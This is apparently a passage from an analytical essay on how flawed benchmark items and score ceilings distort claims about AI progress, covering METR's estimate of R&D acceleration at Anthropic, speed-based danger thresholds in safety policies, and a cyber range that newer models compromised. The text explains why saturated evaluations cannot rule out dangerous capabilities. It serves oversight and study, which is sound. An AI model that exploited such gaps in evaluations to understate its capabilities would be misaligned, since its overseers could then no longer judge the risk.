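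Even with accurate times, an extra hour of task length may not add the same difficulty everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models, while difficulty rises steadily with length over most of the rest of the range. A small gain in ability could therefore move a model from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took a much larger gain. They see no reason why tasks longer than those in the old suite must follow the earlier pattern. If tasks of 40 to 160 hours turned out to be about equally hard, a slight improvement could double the horizon twice in quick succession. If difficulty rose unusually steeply over some range of lengths, steady progress could look like a stall.

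## What follows for claims about the pace and danger of AI

Bad items and score ceilings lead to four common mistakes about AI progress. Anyone who has the necessary scores can check for each one fairly easily.

| What people conclude | What may have happened instead | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has slowed | Scores are nearing the answer-key or difficulty ceiling | See whether the same models also bunch together on harder tests |
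| A new model is a leap forward | The benchmark's makers corrected the key between the two scores | Score older models on the corrected version |
| Progress has sped up | A harder test replaced a saturated one | Run several models on both tests |
| A model is still below a danger threshold | The ceiling keeps every model below it | Compare the threshold with the ceiling |

Corrected answer keys cause confusion when people mix scores from the old and new versions of a benchmark. The newsletter Understanding AI gives a score of 44.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 on the original Humanity's Last Exam. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 48.2% on the version that Zhai and colleagues repaired. The newer model would look worse on a chart that combined these two scores, but Gemini 3 Pro scored only 40.4% on the original version.

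Replacing a saturated test can change the slope of the score trend even if both answer keys are perfect. Suppose ability rises by a steady 14 points a year on a capability index, and scores on two tests follow the index's S-shaped curve with a slope of 0.1. The old test has a difficulty of 130 and the new one 160.

| Year | Ability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 144 | 80% | 17% |
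| 3 | 158 | 94% | 45% |
| 4 | 172 | 99% | 77% |
| 5 | 186 | 99.6% | 93% |

Someone who follows the old test up to year 3 and the new one afterwards sees yearly gains of 30, 14, 32 and 16 points. The pace of progress seems to slow, then more than double, then slow again. A capability index avoids this by placing both tests on one scale, but it depends on an estimate of how much harder the new test is, and an error in that estimate also changes the slope.

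### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that progress has sped up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For eleven weeks, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

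METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't comparable with Epoch's.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AECI scores have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From this and other evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year before,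 without mentioning the restriction to well-specified tasks.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

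A simplified example shows why this assumption matters. Suppose a model passes every item easier than its ability and fails the rest, so its score is the share of items it is able to solve. Successive models, a year apart, score 50%, 90% and 97%. How the second year's gain in ability compares with the first depends on how the items' difficulty is spread.

| Spread of item difficulty | Second year's gain, relative to the first |
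|---|---|
| Even | 0.18 |
| Normal (a bell curve) | 0.47 |
| Cauchy (a bell-like curve with many extreme items) | 2.4 |

The same three scores can mean that the pace of progress fell to less than a fifth of what it was or that it more than doubled. AECI has far more data, and overlapping tests limit the choice of curves. But near the top of a test, a small change in score can reflect almost any change in ability, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

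Saturation could bias the estimated 1.9-fold speed-up in either direction. Uncorrected bad items compress the top of an index, which would understate recent growth. Saturation also makes the estimate depend on a few newer, harder tests whose difficulty is uncertain. METR's chart shows recent growth of about 29 points a year, so a 1.9-fold speed-up implies an earlier rate of about 15. If an error in the difficulty of the hardest tests added or removed 5 points over the year, the true speed-up would be 1.6 or 2.2, respectively.

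### A new slope, a jump or a late arrival

The speed-up also depends on where the analyst lets the trend change. Anthropic fitted its index with two breakpoints when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6, growth rose to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The second figure is based on very few models after the break, so one unusually strong model can make the slope almost arbitrarily steep.

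Later data made a lasting change in pace more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. The unreleased models that METR added don't fit that pattern, and they helped raise the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's system cards, to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old slope also matches the data well.

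The choice between these two descriptions has a limited effect on a forecast. If the old rate was 15 points a year, a slope 1.63 times as steep would add about 25 points over the next year, compared with 29 for METR's trend. A jump with no change in slope would add only 15, but the unreleased models are evidence against that version.

METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later growth look more impressive than it was.

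After METR's assessment appeared, a LessWrong writer proposed another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, when the company started training reasoning models at large scale. Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace doubled. On this reading, each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, and Anthropic's speedup may be a later result of the same shift to reasoning models. If AI assistance had doubled the pace a second time, the industry's leading edge should now be advancing about four times as fast as it was before 2024, but it is not.

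This fits the 1.4 well. METR's baseline period includes the months when OpenAI was already moving at its faster pace, so adding OpenAI's models raises the old rate and lowers the ratio. But the two explanations can both be partly true. METR suspects other causes mattered a great deal when the speed-up began in late 2025, and it puts AI's share at perhaps 80% by October 2026. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A chart can't show which of the remaining causes was at work, and METR relied on evidence it could not publish.

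The scale itself is also disputed. Epoch AI cites METR's time horizons as support for the 2024 speed-up on its own index, because their growth rate rose by 40% in October of that year. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that both measures may share an artefact, because people build benchmarks in response to the models they have. If test makers choose tasks that the newest models are starting to do well, those models' scores will rise quickly. The objection doesn't show that the speed-up was an artefact, but it does make the agreement between the two measures weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Epoch AI is itself cautious about the exact rate because, in a comparison of four measures, three showed strong evidence of acceleration but several curves fitted each of them well.

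### What the redactions hide

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures from training, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and says readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

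The redactions matter especially because benchmark scores have a maximum, while some other measures of progress do not. For example, a company can estimate how much less computing power it needs to train a model to a given standard, and that estimate isn't limited by an answer-key ceiling as long as the standard is below it. If the hidden evidence includes measures like this, METR may have good grounds for trusting the speed-up, but outsiders can't assess those grounds. Even so, METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain uncertain how to combine it.

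People have already built larger conclusions on the estimate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. New algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power stays on its old path, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that the labour speed-up was a factor of 4 to 9 at the start, rising to perhaps 10 now because good ideas get harder to find.

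Suppose compute and algorithms each used to contribute half of the growth, and AI accounts for all of the speed-up. If the overall speed-up is S, the required labour factor is (2S − 1)², and the squaring magnifies any error in measuring S.

| Overall speed-up (S) | Implied speed-up of researchers' labour |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 7.8 |
| 2.9 | 23 |

METR's range from different assumptions about task difficulty therefore becomes a range from 1.4 to 23. Cotra points out that 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls on the company's chat system, where they said that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast. Brinsa notes that METR treated these polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

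### A steady line at Google DeepMind

By contrast, Google DeepMind found in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

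The two findings don't contradict each other, because they concern different companies, indices and periods. A steady line on an index is open to the same doubts as a rising one. If an index has many saturated tests and its curves don't account for bad items, true growth at 1.3 times the old pace could easily show up as no change. Google DeepMind could test this by repeating its calculation without the tests where its best models score near the maximum.

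*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports a later and quite different statement from the company. In an interview from 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI can contribute a great deal to a lab's progress without changing the rate of that progress, for instance if each further advance also takes more work. Faster releases don't prove faster progress either, since a company can release more models with smaller differences between them.

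Data from everyday work suggest slower growth than the benchmarks do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds much shorter time horizons on real work than METR's chart implies. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. These findings don't make the benchmark trend wrong, because METR's conclusion was about well-specified tasks and Naam's data are about messier work. But anyone who uses an index to predict AI's effect on research needs both kinds of data.

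### A danger threshold defined by speed

Some safety policies base decisions directly on trend claims. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

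Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged that AI had considerably sped up the company's research, but put the factor at less than 2. A private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

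No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the outcome depends on the burden of proof. If the company must act only when the evidence shows a factor above 2, an estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't require action. If it must act unless the evidence rules out a factor of 2, the same estimate does. The second rule is more sensible for an early warning, because it requires action while the estimate is still uncertain.

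METR took a similar position in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreeing that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but finding it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, reading METR's later assessment, concluded that Anthropic had crossed it. That conclusion is open to some disagreement, because METR compared recent growth with growth between March 2024 and October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained earlier rate. If part of that period was unusually slow for Anthropic, the factor under the policy would be lower than 1.9.

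Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, although the measurement remained unsettled. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

### What a score can rule out

Other thresholds concern what a model can do. A developer may want to show that a model can't yet carry out a certain kind of cyberattack or replace a junior researcher. This requires a test that can establish an upper limit on the model's ability, which a saturated test can't do. If the grading is sound and the model hasn't memorised the answers, passing every item shows that the model has at least the tested ability, but not how much more it can do.

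Even below the ceiling, bad items make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer decides that 85% accuracy on the valid items of a 200-item test marks a dangerous ability. If up to 10% of the items may be bad, the cautious assumption is that correct responses never pass them (m = 0), and the limit for the recorded score is

0.90 × 85% = 76.5%

A model that scores 80% may have an accuracy of 89% on valid items, which would put it over the 85% limit. Sampling error calls for a further margin, so a developer needs a score of no more than about 71% to be 95% confident that a model is under the limit. If a model scores between 71% and 85%, the developer can't use the test to establish this with that confidence, even though the score is below the published threshold.

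In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the automated evaluations that Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous research ability in earlier models. So the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and they said no.

Staff opinions have no ceiling, but they have other defects. The part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research also relied on a staff survey. METR reviewed that part and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Colleagues who use the same model for similar work will also tend to misjudge it in similar ways. If their errors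 were as strongly correlated as those of the nine AI judges described earlier, 16 answers would be worth about 2.3 independent ones.

METR criticized the question as well as the answers, because asking whether a model can fully automate research overlooks the possibility that it speeds up research substantially long before that. METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, based on evidence from outside the risk report. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model couldn't do the work, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated a key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the case also relied substantially on internal test suites and monitoring that outsiders could not see.

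By August 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but it was noticeably less confident because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to a blog post on the risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The same thing happened to cybersecurity tests a few months later. The UK AI Security Institute runs cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), the institute reports that both OpenAI models compromised its hardest range, unaided, in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in.

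GPT-5.6 Sol's consistent failure on the range put an upper limit on its measured ability. It was evidence that the model couldn't reliably take over a network of this kind under these conditions, although ten failures in ten runs are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a success rate of up to 26%. For the two newer models, the range provides only a lower limit. It can't show whether they would just manage a network like this one or could defeat much stronger defences, and it can't separate them by success rate.

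Even the lower limit needs qualifying. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, which is appropriate for measuring ability, but no defenders were active, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. Like lax grading on a benchmark, that error lets a model pass without doing everything the task was meant to require. The institute regards the result as support for OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk. That is a reasonable use of a full score, since the claim is that the models have a dangerous ability, not that they lack one.

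### Can new tests keep up?

Saturation is in principle temporary, because people can always write harder tests. Understanding AI describes this cycle as normal. MMLU saturated, and its lead author helped to create Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best model at release scored 13.4%. Today's models still fail some tasks in METR's longer suite. Newsroom America reports, for example, that they did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor called the move towards more creative evaluations a welcome change. Epoch AI's set of unsolved Erdős problems also leaves plenty of room for higher scores. As long as tests like these exist, their scores can put an upper bound on some abilities.

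Pessimists reply that such tests cost more and stay useful for less time with each generation. If METR wanted two human completion times for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, specialists would have to work 3,200 hours even if every attempt succeeded. At $300 an hour, that is nearly $1 million, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. The work also takes months, during which the models improve. According to one forecast from early 2026, no benchmark built by the end of that year will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities by mid-2027 if progress continues at the same rate.

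Test makers also have difficulty knowing how hard a new test should be. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. A test maker relying on this forecast could have considered 40-hour tasks a cautious upper limit. By November, GPT-6 Astra was completing tasks about a working week long, so the test would already have been running out of hard enough tasks.

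A harder test can mostly fix trend claims even if it arrives late, because researchers can run older models on it and reconstruct the missing part of the curve. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know the upper limit of its capabilities before the release. A harder test that appears six months later can only show whether the decision was a mistake.

New tests also tend to measure something slightly different from the old ones. Failure on an unsolved Erdős problem is weak evidence about whether a model can run a cyberattack. Open-ended tasks, such as designing an evaluation, test abilities closer to those that matter for automated research, but they depend on human judges, whose disagreements are a different source of error.

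Developers can turn to other kinds of evidence, but none is a full substitute. Controlled studies of how much AI helps people do real work can take months, about as long as the time between model releases. Outside evaluators who are given access, as in METR's assessment, can find things that no benchmark shows, but the public then has to trust their judgement about material it can't see.

### What a sound report would state

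Developers usually give too little information with a score. An invented example shows how much can depend on one missing number. Three models, released a year apart, score 72%, 86% and 92% on a test of 1,000 items. The table shows the second year's gain as a multiple of the first year's, measured in log-odds of accuracy on valid items. It assumes that correct responses to bad items are always marked wrong.

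| Bad-item share (ε) | Second year's gain, relative to the first | Natural headline |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.72 | Progress is slowing |
| 3% | 0.86 | Progress is slowing a little |
| 6% | 1.2 | Progress is speeding up |
| 7% | 1.6 | Progress is speeding up fast |
| 8% | No upper limit | The test can't tell |

Suppose reviewers check 200 random items and find 12 bad ones. The best estimate of ε is 6%, with an interval of about 3% to 10%, so four of the five headlines remain possible. A sound report would give this interval, explain how the reviewers chose and checked the items, and state any assumptions about m. It would also give the answer-key ceiling, here 94% with a range of 90% to 97%. The third model's 92% falls inside that range, so the report should mark the score as capped and give only a lower bound for the model's ability. The second year's gain was then probably at least about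 0.86 times the first year's, and the scores set no upper limit on it. Sampling error in the three scores would lower that minimum somewhat.

A report should also give the dataset version, the number of items and attempts, and the grader for every score. When any of these change, rerunning at least a few older models under the new conditions shows how much of the difference in scores comes from the change. If the older models are no longer available, the chart should have a break in the line.

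Results under other reasonable assumptions belong next to the main result, not in an appendix. METR did this when it published the range of 1.1 to 2.9 and the figure of 1.4 for all developers, both of which are more informative than the 1.9 alone. Anthropic could, without naming any internal benchmark, publish the share of AECI's tests on which its best model is within a few points of the maximum score, the estimated share of bad items in those tests, and the speed-up after leaving them out.

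Before testing a model against a danger threshold, the developer should state which score would count as crossing it, which score would be low enough to rule that out, and what happens if the score falls in between. If the ceiling's plausible range includes the threshold, a score near the top can't rule out that the model has crossed it. Publishing item-level results would let outsiders redo these calculations if a later audit finds more bad items. For a private test, the developer could publish passes and fails under coded item numbers without revealing the questions.
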